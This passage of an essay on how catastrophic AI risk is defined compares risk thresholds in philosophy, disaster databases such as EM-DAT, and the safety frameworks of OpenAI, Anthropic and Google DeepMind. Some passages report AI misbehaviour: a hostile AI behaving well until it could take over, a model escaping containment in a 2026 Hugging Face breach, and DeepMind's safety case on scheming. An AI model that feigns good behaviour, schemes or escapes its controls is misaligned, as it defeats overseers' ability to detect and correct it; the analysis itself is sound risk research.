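| Everyone, with a 20% extinction risk in each later century | 100,000 | 500,000 |
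| Everyone, with the risk falling to 0.1% a century after this one | 100,000 | 100 million |
| Everyone, with Bostrom's 10^16 future lives | 100,000 | 100 billion |

B still leads in Thorstad's pessimistic case, but by a factor of five rather than a million. If B's designers had overestimated its effect tenfold, which is easy to do with a number this small, A would lead. On Bostrom's figure, the same error would not change the ranking. Thorstad's objection therefore makes the choice depend on how well each programme works, but it does not show that smaller disasters should come first.

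Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, also objects that Bostrom's "millionth of a percentage point" makes a large reduction sound tiny, because it refers to cumulative risk over a billion years. To have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long, humanity would need to reduce its risk to about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about existential risk put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. The reduction would also have to last for millions of centuries, over which people alive today have little influence.

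Thorstad also raises an objection about background risk, the danger from everything a programme does not address. Millett and Snyder-Beattie had estimated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce biological risk by 1%. One of their three models gave a cost of $31 to $1,600 per year of life saved. When Thorstad recalculated it assuming that humanity faces a total existential risk of 20% a century, the cost rose to between $12,500 and $625,000. With a total risk of 1%, it hardly changed. He puts the best global health charities at about $100 per year of life. People saved from a plague can still die of something else, so whether biosecurity can compete with malaria nets may depend on how dangerous AI is.

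### Losses that fall short of the line

Maxipok also assumes that avoiding existential catastrophe is nearly the only way to improve the long-term future. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi reject this in *Beyond Existential Risk*, published by the research group Forethought in 2026. In their main example, small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut this century's extinction risk from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable at all later times.

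Let the future be worth 100 if humanity survives without the government. Refusing the government gives an expected value of 0.99 × 100 = 99, and accepting it gives 95. MacAskill and Assadi divide this change into a gain of 1, because survival becomes more likely, and a loss of 5, because the surviving civilisation is worse. Anyone who follows Maxipok considers only the gain and accepts the government.

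The rule would be safe if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to some very high value. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. They take three arguments for it seriously but find none convincing. The first is that any reasonably good society eventually works out what is best and does it. The second is that value has a ceiling that many good futures would nearly reach. The third is that the best use of resources is so much better than the others that only futures devoted to it are worth much. One reason they doubt Dichotomy is that groups with different values could divide up the resources of space. The future could then contain any fraction of the best possible value, and people could change that fraction now by influencing who has power when the resources are divided.

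These effects would also have to last. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, since it could copy itself and check the copies against stored originals. They consider such a lock-in at least as likely this century as extinction. If they are wrong and only the end of civilisation has permanent effects, the rule would only require keeping some civilisation of human origin going. That would remove the case for work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because an AI that replaced humanity might carry on a civilisation of its own. The case for one of the field's main priorities therefore depends on the difference between extinction and existential risk.

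*Against Maxipok* proposes a wider category of "grand challenges", where the decisions people make change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Greaves's threshold for an existential catastrophe was 50% or 90%. A participant in the paper's forum discussion replied that most lock-ins with predictable long-term effects would leave the future less than a tenth as good, so they already count as existential catastrophes. If so, the old rule needs little change. The dispute is about how common permanent losses of 5% or 30% of the future's value would be, and there is no track record to settle it.

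### How small a probability deserves attention

Programme B changes the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, which many people would consider negligible. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to present risks. He argues that wrongly dismissing a danger to everyone would do far more harm than wrongly investigating it, so those who want to set it aside carry the heavier burden of proof.

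He offers commercial aviation's rate of serious accidents, about one per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. The limit is crude partly because he does not say what corresponds to a flight. It could be a new model, a year of use or the whole development of AI, and the choice makes an enormous difference to how strict the limit is.

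Taken literally, the principle also sets no lower limit on the acceptable probability. If one in 10 million is acceptable for a plane with 200 people aboard, and the acceptable probability falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for all of humanity is about one in 400 trillion. Nobody can estimate a probability that small. Philosophers call a related problem Pascal's mugging, in which someone can justify any demand by claiming that refusing it will cause a vast enough harm. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a good answer for the risk as a whole, but it helps less with Programme B, whose effect is tiny even if the risk is large.

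A risk can meet a low bar for attention and still rank low among priorities. Price's principle gives a reason to investigate both programmes, but it doesn't determine which one to fund. A shared label can also lead people to misapply the principle. A one in 10 million chance of extinction amounts to about 820 expected deaths, while the same chance of an event with 51 casualties amounts to about five millionths of an expected casualty. If both events are called "catastrophic", people may apply the low bar to the smaller one or demand the ordinary standard of proof for the larger one.

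### Smaller disasters as stand-ins

Price would like the same community to handle both short-term and long-term AI risks, partly because institutions will have to govern both. If the same safeguards also prevented both, there would be much less need to rank them. In an online exchange about AI risk, one participant preferred the term "catastrophe avoidance" because it sounded more plausible than existential risk, didn't require winning an argument about extinction, and avoided the confusion between "existential" and "extinction". But they admitted that the term might make people feel the danger less. Another participant thought it obscured the issue, since it could also describe a bank avoiding a $500 million loss.

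The first participant answered that an AI unable to cause a catastrophe on that scale probably could not cause an existential one either. This is a reasonable argument for watching smaller dangers, because AI may become able to cause them first. It gives less support to the claim that preventing smaller dangers prevents the largest ones, which depends on how many causes they share.

Suppose AI poses a 5% risk of extinction, and one percentage point of that comes from people using AI to make pathogens. A safeguard that halves this risk lowers the total to 4.5%, a reduction of one tenth. If all the smaller AI disasters came from the same source, the safeguard would reduce them by half. Someone who judged progress by the smaller disasters would then overestimate the reduction in extinction risk fivefold.

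In other cases the overlap is nearly complete. In Shulman and Thornley's pathogen example, safer research halves both the chance of an outbreak of more than 1,000 infections and the existential risk, because every catastrophe in the example begins with such an outbreak. Early detection affects whether an outbreak becomes a catastrophe, and might not reduce the number of outbreaks. The result for safer research also assumes that laboratories that adopt the new practices are as likely as others to produce the worst pathogens, but a group that is trying to kill everyone probably won't adopt them.

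Participants in the exchange also suggested that a hostile AI might behave well until it could take over, and so cause no smaller catastrophe that anyone could learn from. One of them suspected that AIs that cause problems for a civilisation may be different in kind from AIs that overthrow it. If so, safeguards that rely on catching bad behaviour could work well against the first kind and fail against the second. Limits on what a system can reach, such as keeping it away from weapons and the computers it runs on, have a better chance of working against both because they do not depend on detecting bad behaviour first.

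## What disaster databases show about thresholds

Disaster researchers have worked with casualty thresholds for decades and can compare them with thousands of real events, which nobody who defines catastrophic AI risk can do yet. Their best-known collection is EM-DAT, the Emergency Events Database, which now covers more than 27,000 disasters since 1900. A research centre at the University of Louvain launched it in 1988, with support from the World Health Organization and the Belgian government, to help humanitarian agencies and governments respond to emergencies.

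### How an event gets into EM-DAT

EM-DAT includes an event if it leaves at least ten people dead or missing, if it injures, displaces or otherwise affects at least 100, or if a government declares an emergency or calls for international help. There is no financial threshold. For older events without reliable figures, EM-DAT's staff may also accept a description such as "the worst disaster in the country".

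EM-DAT staff check news agencies, UN reports and reinsurers' catalogues every day. When they find a possible disaster, they open a private entry, which they publish once at least two sources confirm that the event meets one of the entry criteria. If the sources disagree about the death toll, the database manager chooses a figure without a fixed rule. Delforge, Wathelet and colleagues, who run the database, explain in *EM-DAT* that a report of "thousands affected" is entered as 2,000. The number that staff compare with an exact threshold is therefore often an estimate.

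For very large disasters, EM-DAT's exclusions matter more than its threshold. The database leaves out war, violence and terrorism, and it counts technological disasters only if they were accidents. According to Delforge and colleagues, it has always left out pandemics too. It therefore omits the Spanish flu and both world wars, which Bostrom and Ćirković used as examples of global catastrophes. It also omits COVID-19. EM-DAT would include a software fault that derailed a train and killed a dozen passengers, but not the deliberate release of a biological weapon made using an AI model, however many people died.

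The ten-death threshold also suits some hazards better than others. Delforge and colleagues say the criteria are often too low to be practical for epidemics, presumably because common diseases regularly kill ten people somewhere.

### What the count misses

The number of disasters in EM-DAT climbs steeply from the 1960s, but Delforge and colleagues attribute much of the rise to better reporting of events with few deaths. EM-DAT's staff strongly recommend leaving out data from before 2000 when measuring trends. Coverage also varies between countries. About a third of the 275 heatwaves in the database for 2000 to 2024 struck just seven countries, among them Japan, India, France and the United States. Sub-Saharan Africa has few entries despite its hot climate. Officials usually have to estimate heatwave deaths by comparing total deaths with the number they would normally expect, which is difficult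 in a country that doesn't register deaths reliably.

An event can fall below a threshold because nobody counted the victims. Indirect deaths are especially easy to miss. A flood may drown a few people and kill many more through disease in the following weeks, but EM-DAT's sources tend to report only the drownings.

The ten-death threshold visibly affects the database's totals. When Delforge and colleagues added up the deaths by size of event, the total for events with fewer than ten deaths was far below the total for events with 10 to 19. The drop comes from the entry rules rather than from the floods and storms themselves, because an event with fewer than ten deaths is included only if it meets one of the other criteria.

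How much a database's threshold distorts its death total depends on the hazard. A few enormous earthquakes account for most earthquake deaths, so leaving out the small ones hardly changes the total. Flood deaths are spread more evenly between small and large events, so a database without small floods loses a noticeable share of them. Nobody knows yet which pattern harm from AI will follow. People who watch only for the largest incidents will miss little if it resembles earthquakes, but they could miss a good part of the harm if it resembles floods, even with a threshold as low as California's 50 casualties.

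### The village of 90

Delforge and colleagues present the missing small disasters as a problem of data quality. *EM-DAT and quantitative analysis*, an essay on PreventionWeb, a UN-run website for disaster specialists, adds a moral complaint. The essay expresses gratitude for the database but calls its thresholds of 10 deaths and 100 people affected arbitrary, and says that 11 and 99 would have served as well. In a hypothetical village of 90 people with no power to declare an emergency, lightning kills nine and the rest get through it with help from nearby. EM-DAT leaves the event out because the death toll is one short of the threshold and the village has fewer than 100 people. If the neighbours who helped lived across an international border, the same event might be included as a call for international assistance.

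The village has lost a tenth of its people. Many researchers would call the death of a tenth of humanity a global catastrophe, so the lightning strike would count as a catastrophe for the village under a proportional test, but it would not count under an absolute test with a threshold of ten deaths.

The lightning strike is a good example, but it shows less than it seems to. A threshold of nine would be open to the same objection, because it would exclude a village of 80 that lost eight people. EM-DAT's formal definition would probably exclude the lightning strike anyway, because the villagers coped without outside help, so in this case the arbitrary number gives the same result as the principle behind it.

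The essay's criticism of the emergency test is stronger. Leaders may avoid declaring an emergency because they fear looking incompetent, or may declare one to seem decisive and take credit for the aid. Their legal powers to declare one have also changed greatly since 1900. Aid from a colonial power might not have counted as international before independence, but clearly did afterwards. A test that depends on official decisions therefore partly measures politics, to a degree that changes over time, whereas the ten-death threshold has at least kept the same meaning.

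A network of Latin American researchers developed DesInventar, a disaster inventory, in 1994 to capture the losses that EM-DAT misses. Its compilers use official records, newspapers and academic work to list disasters of every size, down to the level of a single town. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) later helped extend it to the Caribbean, Asia and Africa. UNDRR notes that official emergency agencies tend not to record disasters that communities can cope with by themselves, so these agencies are not enough as a source. Marulanda et al. (2018) found that such disasters are often invisible at the national level, although their accumulated effects hold back local development and help to keep poor people poor.

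The lower threshold makes comparison harder. DesInventar depends on voluntary contributions, so its coverage varies by country and year. PreventionWeb's *New UN database to help countries tap climate 'loss and damage' fund* adds that governments define hazards differently. Differences between two countries in the database may therefore partly reflect how thoroughly each one looked for losses. UNDRR plans to replace DesInventar with a new tracking system. In March 2026 the UN endorsed the first global framework for disaster statistics, according to Waatea News' *United Nations adopts global framework to measure disaster risk and impacts* (2026).

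Insurers have not settled on a common cut-off either. A report of a 2019 meeting of EM-DAT's technical advisers describes a survey of five global databases, all with different thresholds. The reinsurer Munich Re's database, NatCatSERVICE, had no precise threshold and used different cut-offs for different publications. That is sensible for a company that holds the underlying records, but it makes the published totals hard for outsiders to compare.

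### Recording, studying and acting

Much of the disagreement about these numbers comes from expecting one threshold to serve several purposes. People can use a threshold to decide what to record, what to study or when to act, and a number that suits one purpose may be wrong for another.

Disaster databases have good reason to set a low death threshold for recording events. Researchers who think EM-DAT's threshold of ten deaths is too low can remove the smaller events and recount, but most events with five deaths were never entered and can't be recovered from the database. Staff time and the quality of sources limit how low the threshold can be.

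Disaster researchers can choose a higher threshold and change it later. UNDRR, under its earlier name UNISDR, called a disaster "intensive" if it killed at least 30 people or destroyed at least 600 houses, and "extensive" if it fell below both figures. It used the distinction to show how much harm smaller disasters do across more than 80 countries. The International Institute for Environment and Development's *Extensive Risk Thematic Note* points out that another threshold separates these small disasters from the everyday hazards that kill people one at a time.

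Thresholds for studying global catastrophes are far higher than those in disaster databases. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the UN disaster office and the International Science Council, Sundaram and Mani (2025) trace the threshold of 10% of the world's population to a 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation. They call it arbitrary but useful as shorthand. In 2022, Kemp and colleagues proposed 25%, together with severe disruption of global systems such as food, because they wanted a category for catastrophes without historical precedent.

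High thresholds leave researchers with very few cases to study. Even on the highest estimate of 100 million deaths, the Spanish flu killed 5.4% of the people then alive, so it falls short of the 10% threshold, which the Black Death meets. Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold of 10 million deaths would include the Spanish flu and both world wars, giving researchers several cases from the age of modern records to compare. A poor choice of threshold weakens the study, but researchers can repeat the work with 1% if 10% proves too strict to be useful.

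When a threshold triggers action, false alarms and missed threats can both do harm. Sundaram and Mani describe a trigger that worked well. In late 2024, astronomers discovered an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that seemed to have more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth, the level at which the International Asteroid Warning Network had agreed to respond. Its members met, shared what they knew with governments and arranged more observations, which had ruled out the danger by April 2025. A false alarm at 1% was acceptable because the response took so few resources. Launching a spacecraft to deflect the asteroid would have required much better evidence.

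Under the WHO's procedure for outbreaks, national officials first assess an event by how far it might spread, how unusual or serious it is, and whether it threatens healthcare, travel or trade. If the result passes a set threshold, they must notify the WHO, whose director-general then decides whether to declare an international emergency. The declaration leads only to recommendations, which countries may ignore. Sundaram and Mani note that governments mostly acted on their own during COVID-19.

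EM-DAT uses its numerical thresholds only to decide which events to record. A flood that kills ten people qualifies, but reaching that number doesn't oblige anyone to act. Sometimes the action comes first, since an event can enter the database because a government declared an emergency.

EM-DAT's thresholds also apply only to events that have already happened, whereas AI laws apply similar thresholds to events that have not. A database manager can wait for a second source, but an AI developer has to estimate how many people a future incident might hurt and how likely it is. California's statute sets a number for casualties but not for probability, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". The asteroid network instead set a number for probability.

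Suppose two developers agree that their models have a one-in-a-million chance of helping somebody kill 60 people, but only one of them considers that chance material. They would comply with the law differently, and lowering the casualty threshold to 40 would not change that. For a risk assessment, the lack of a probability threshold may matter more than the choice between 50 and 100 casualties, because few people could forecast the casualties of an unprecedented incident to within a factor of two.

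### Hazards that can escalate

Casualty counts also arrive late. A coach crash and the first cluster of a new virus may each kill ten people in a week, but only the virus could go on to kill millions. Knowing which hazards can grow this way would help in deciding when to act.

*Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), published by the UN disaster office, surveyed specialists on which of the 302 hazards on a UN list could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe. Sundaram and Mani had prepared their review for this study. The study used 254 responses and ranked hazards by how far respondents agreed. All 26 people who gave a view on international armed conflict thought it could escalate. For flash floods, 38 said yes and 39 said no.

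The ten hazards with the most agreement were:

- volcanic gases and aerosols
- deadly pandemics
- antimicrobial resistance
- harmful algal blooms
- nuclear weapons and nuclear winter
- radiation
- infrastructure disruption
- failures and attacks involving internet-connected devices
- international armed conflict
- environmental damage from conflict

The original list omitted AI and climate change, and respondents named both as missing. Stauffer and colleagues treat them as processes that can create or worsen many other hazards. AI could help somebody engineer a pathogen, for example, or push a political crisis towards war.

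The ranking is weak evidence about priorities because it measures how many people think escalation is possible, not how likely it is. Stauffer and colleagues dropped any hazard with fewer than five responses, which may be why asteroid impacts missed the top ten while harmful algal blooms made it. The more useful part of their work is a list of traits that dangerous hazards share, such as spreading by themselves, setting off failures in several systems at once and overwhelming the usual emergency response. People can look for these traits before many victims have died. The WHO's questions about spread and strain on healthcare already do roughly this.

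The same choice arises when people grade AI incidents by severity. The 2026 breach of Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped containment, would get the lowest grade on any scale based on casualties. It could get a much higher grade on a scale based on whether the model had spread or had got past the controls meant to stop it. Both grades would be accurate, so anyone who publishes a severity score needs to say whether it describes the harm done or the potential for worse harm.

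Sundaram and Mani's review mixes up the probability of a hazard with the probability of an outcome. It contrasts Ord's 1 in 10,000 chance of an existential catastrophe from a volcano this century with a figure of 1 in 6 from a 2022 article by Mani and Michael Cassidy. It also reports the article's argument that such severe underestimates can steer money away from volcanic risk. But Stauffer and colleagues give 1 in 6 as the chance of an eruption of magnitude 7 or greater, not of an existential catastrophe. The two figures could both be right, because a 1 in 6 chance of such an eruption would produce Ord's 1 in 10,000 if about one in 1,700 of these eruptions led to existential catastrophe.

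Cassidy and Mani may still be right that preparing for large eruptions deserves more money. Stauffer and colleagues cite estimates that a large eruption could leave between 1 billion and 2.9 billion people with less food, and they found no global fund dedicated to preparing for one. That is a strong case for spending more, even if Ord is right. The episode shows that specialists can turn a difference between categories into a dispute about the facts and then use it in an argument about funding, though it doesn't show that any funder was misled.

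### Deaths or dollars

Unlike EM-DAT's criteria, most definitions of catastrophic AI risk can be met by a set amount of financial damage instead of casualties. Together, the two thresholds imply a monetary value per casualty, which is $20 million in California's definition.

Governments use the value of a statistical life to decide how much to spend on safety. If each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death, which is the value Shulman and Thornley used. For comparison, the last column of the table multiplies each casualty threshold by this value, treating every casualty as a death.

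| Definition | People | Money | Money per person | The same people at $7 million each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, severe harm | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Around $100 million | Tens of billions of dollars |
| California, SB 53 | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million | $350 million |
| New York, first version of its RAISE Act | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million | $700 million |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million | $10 trillion | $1 million | $70 trillion |
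| Saeri and colleagues | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 | $7 trillion |

The rates differ by a factor of about 1,000, probably because people chose a round number of deaths and a round sum of money that each sounded catastrophic, without dividing one by the other. The value of a statistical life is an imperfect guide because it comes from small risks spread over many people. Someone could reasonably think 1 million deaths in one disaster are worse than 1 million deaths in separate accidents.

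If a definition equates one death with far less than the official value of $7 million, a financial disaster can qualify much more easily than a deadly one. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, the top level requires $100 billion of damage or 1 million deaths, but at the official value those deaths would be equivalent to $7 trillion, 70 times as much. Under OpenAI's definition, the death threshold is easier to meet.

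Which definition sets the higher bar depends on whether harm is measured in deaths or money. The study's death threshold is hundreds of times higher than OpenAI's, but its financial threshold is lower. An AI-driven market crash that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count as catastrophic in the study but fall short of OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. A plague that killed 20,000 people would be severe harm under OpenAI's definition but would not reach the study's top level unless it was also very expensive.

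The word "or" also keeps the two kinds of harm separate. Suppose an AI-enabled attack in California kills or seriously injures 40 people and destroys $900 million of property. At the statute's rate of $20 million per casualty, the combined harm is equivalent to $1.7 billion, yet the attack meets neither test. An attack that seriously injured 51 people but caused no deaths or property damage would meet the casualty test. The rate per death is uncertain because California counts serious injuries as well as deaths. If only five of 50 casualties were deaths, $1 billion would correspond to $200 million per death.

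EM-DAT's records suggest that the financial test will be harder to apply consistently. Only about a fifth of them include a figure for economic damage, and Delforge and colleagues report that insured losses are better covered than uninsured ones. The same physical destruction also costs more where property is expensive. An incident in a rich, well-insured city is therefore more likely to reach $1 billion in damage and to have records showing that it did.

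Inflation also lowers the real value of money thresholds, which is why EM-DAT's staff adjust past losses for it. With inflation at 3% a year, $1 billion in 20 years will be worth about $550 million in today's money. Inflation doesn't affect a threshold of 50 casualties, but the financial threshold will become slightly easier to meet every year unless legislators raise it periodically.

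## How AI companies define the worst outcomes

At the end of 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI meant much the same thing by "catastrophic risk". Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September and gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published in December, used the same damage figure but referred to "many individuals" instead of giving a number of victims. It also stated that the term included existential risk.

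OpenAI has since changed its term to "severe harm" and specified a number of victims, while Anthropic has kept its term and removed the numbers. Each company also publishes a second document that covers the legal definitions.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) reports that 11 other companies have adopted policies similar to Anthropic's. All the policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) rely on capability thresholds. Companies can't test how many people a model will kill, so they test whether it can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, and add safeguards if it can. The definition of the worst outcome matters mainly earlier, when companies decide which abilities to test for.

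### OpenAI's high bar

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) sets the threshold for severe harm at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, and keeps the financial figure from 2023. OpenAI explained that its other safety work covers many lesser harms, and that it set a high bar here so that the worst risks would get "attention commensurate with their magnitude". The worry is reasonable, since grouping risks under one heading can hide how much worse one is than another.

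The category is still very wide, ranging from a few thousand victims to all of humanity. OpenAI partly addresses this with two capability levels. In biology, it associates the lower level, High, with more frequent attacks using known agents, and the upper level, Critical, with new agents that could cause millions of deaths, but neither level treats extinction separately.

The 2025 definition also no longer mentions existential risk. Extinction would count as severe harm, but a permanent loss of human control that killed few people might not. That concern now appears outside the definition, in the entry for one capability. OpenAI gives the risk of losing control of an AI system as one reason for tracking models that can speed up AI research.

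A capability must also pass five tests before OpenAI gives it the closest monitoring. The company based these partly on Meta's Frontier AI Framework:

- Someone can describe a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
- Staff can measure the capability.
- The harm would reach the severity threshold.
- People could not already do the same thing, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021.
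- The harm would be immediate, or nobody could feasibly remedy it.

A harm that builds up slowly, of the kind Kasirzadeh describes, would pass the last test only if it were beyond repair.

OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risks in 2023, arguing that a sufficiently persuasive model could "dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes". It dropped persuasion from the 2025 list. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying in its terms of service and monitor how people used its models. The new definition may have contributed to the removal, since a rigged election can do great damage without killing thousands of people. But the financial threshold was the same in both versions, and persuasion could also have failed one of the other tests. The two documents don't show which reason was decisive.

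OpenAI also changed what it meant by "high". In 2023, the rating that decided whether OpenAI could release a model described the risk left after safeguards, so a very capable model could be rated medium if its safeguards were good enough. In 2025, High described what the model could do, and OpenAI promised not to release such a model until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. Fortune made this change sound larger than it was by reporting that the company would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken steps to reduce the danger, whereas previously it would release nothing above "medium risk". Fortune also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, which was a more substantial loosening.

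### Anthropic's plain meaning

Anthropic's 2023 definition set a scale of harm and also required that an AI model cause the devastation directly and that it could not have happened without the model. Anthropic excluded broader social processes in which AI plays an indirect part, calling them important but outside the policy's scope. But Anthropic can't have meant "directly" very literally, because it also named misuse as a main source of catastrophic risk, and when someone misuses a model, a person carries out the attack. California's law requires only that a model "materially contribute". If a group could have made a poison anyway but finished sooner with a model's help, the case might meet California's test but fail Anthropic's old one.

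Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set a weapons threshold without specifying a death toll. A model met the threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) added the footnote that ties "catastrophic" to existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. The footnote is unchanged in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and which Anthropic still listed as current in December.

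Anthropic describes this as the term's plain meaning, but the meaning seems to vary within the policy. The lower of its two weapons thresholds concerns people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree who make known chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". A chemical attack by such people could kill a great many, but it seems unlikely to threaten human existence or destabilise global systems. "Catastrophic" therefore probably means something less extreme here. Otherwise the threshold would cover almost no chemical weapons, yet Anthropic applies strong protections at this level, including automated filters that block dangerous requests.

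Anthropic changed its higher weapons threshold during 2026 but left the footnote the same. In February, the threshold covered weapons whose damage could go "far beyond" that of COVID-19. By July, it also covered weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19. Anthropic dates the revision to May and says it better tracks the threat the company is worried about.

That change lowered the severity threshold, but Anthropic also raised the capability threshold at the same time, which the definition of "catastrophic" doesn't show. In February a model had to give significant help to, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing. Now it has to replace one of the world's few leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could get from design to release without recruiting one. The July threshold might therefore exclude a model that gives useful but partial help towards something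 far worse than COVID-19, which the February threshold could have covered. It would newly cover a model that fully replaces a specialist on a weapon comparable to COVID-19.

### Google DeepMind leaves it to society

Google DeepMind's researchers have deliberately set no numerical threshold for severe harm. In a 2025 paper on AI safety, they defined severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". Under this definition, existential catastrophes clearly count as severe, but harms that happen regularly, such as fatal car crashes, do not. They wrote that where to draw the line between them "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide", because it depends on how much risk society will tolerate.

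The argument that society should choose the number has some merit, because a company has no special authority to decide how many deaths are acceptable and has an interest in the answer. However, the lower end of the range is odd because it depends on how often a harm happens, not how bad it is. Under a literal reading of this definition, billion-dollar cyberattacks would stop being severe if AI made them routine. A company that waits for society to choose a number also still has to decide whether to release its models in the meantime.

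DeepMind used the term "severe harm" in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the safety case and published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They found that the safety case did not define severe harm, and they did not accept that DeepMind could leave the definition to society. They argued that, without a social consensus, outsiders cannot review the claim unless the company states what scale of harm it means. To continue their review, they set their own threshold of a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

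The choice of threshold affects whether DeepMind's argument works. DeepMind assumed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI under similar oversight would need the stealth of a top human to do so. The reviewers responded with the example of the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which involved no stealth. A faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. The outage refutes DeepMind's assumption if the threshold for severe harm is $1 billion, but $2 billion is far below OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars.

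The reviewers' other example was Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after installing faulty code. That loss is less than half the financial threshold in the definition of severe harm they had just adopted, so it does not qualify. Even careful reviewers with a numerical threshold did not apply it consistently, though their larger point still holds because it needs only one good counterexample.

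The review shows that a missing definition can prevent outside scrutiny. It doesn't show that DeepMind released a model it should have held back. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the safety case in its release decision.

### Two documents, two meanings

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage or losses in a single incident. OpenAI warns that its older Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk", but says it remains the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks.

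| Document | Term | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Catastrophic risk | Thousands of deaths, as an example | Hundreds of billions of dollars, as an example |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Catastrophic risk | "Many individuals" killed or severely harmed | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
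| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Severe harm | No number | No number |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Catastrophic risk | No number | No number |
| OpenAI, May 2026, for regulators | Systemic risk, severe harm | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion |

OpenAI uses "severe harm" in both of its current documents, but the one for regulators sets a casualty threshold at least 40 times lower and a financial threshold at least 200 times lower than the other. The regulatory document's casualty figure also differs slightly from California's, which counts serious injuries as well as deaths. An incident that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet the statute's figure but not OpenAI's. The difference is probably due to loose drafting, because OpenAI gives its figure as an example of what the term includes and says elsewhere that the document covers catastrophic risks as California defines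 them.

The gap between the two documents may have little effect on safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's staff find that a new model can help someone with basic training in biology make a known pathogen, and they expect the worst realistic attack to kill 300 people. Those deaths would count as severe harm in the document for regulators but not in the Preparedness Framework. The model would still reach tier 2 in the document for regulators and the High threshold in the Preparedness Framework, because the two thresholds have nearly identical wording and neither depends on how many people would die. The Preparedness Framework would then require strong protection against misuse before release.

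The documents differ more at the next level, which covers a model that could help an expert develop a new biological agent as dangerous as those in the US government's most serious class. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to halt development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The document for regulators places the same capability in tier 3, but its rules on safeguards don't include that promise. In it, OpenAI says that it will not release a model whose remaining risk is too high, and that it may continue developing one whose remaining risk is acceptable. A regulator who read only this document would not learn of the company's strongest promise about biological weapons. The different casualty figures don't explain the omission, since a new pathogen of this kind would cause far more casualties than either figure.

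The risks a company covers also differ between its documents. OpenAI stopped tracking manipulation as a separate risk in 2025, but its document for regulators includes it as one of four categories. In that document, OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, sets no detailed tiers and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. So a legal requirement can lead a company to cover a risk again without leading it to develop much of a test for that risk.

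Anthropic published its compliance document on 19 December 2025, before any other major AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said the document would meet legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice. The compliance document covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two months later, Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons and references to cyber operations from the voluntary policy.

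Anthropic gave no reason in the new policy for excluding these risks. Williams and Freund suggest that it may now think they are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. If so, Anthropic narrowed its voluntary policy by using a strict sense of "catastrophic", while the legal definition kept the excluded risks in a public document. Nuclear risks may have been excluded for another reason. OpenAI points out that building a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge, specialised equipment and material that is very hard to get, so a model might add little to the danger however many people the weapon could kill.

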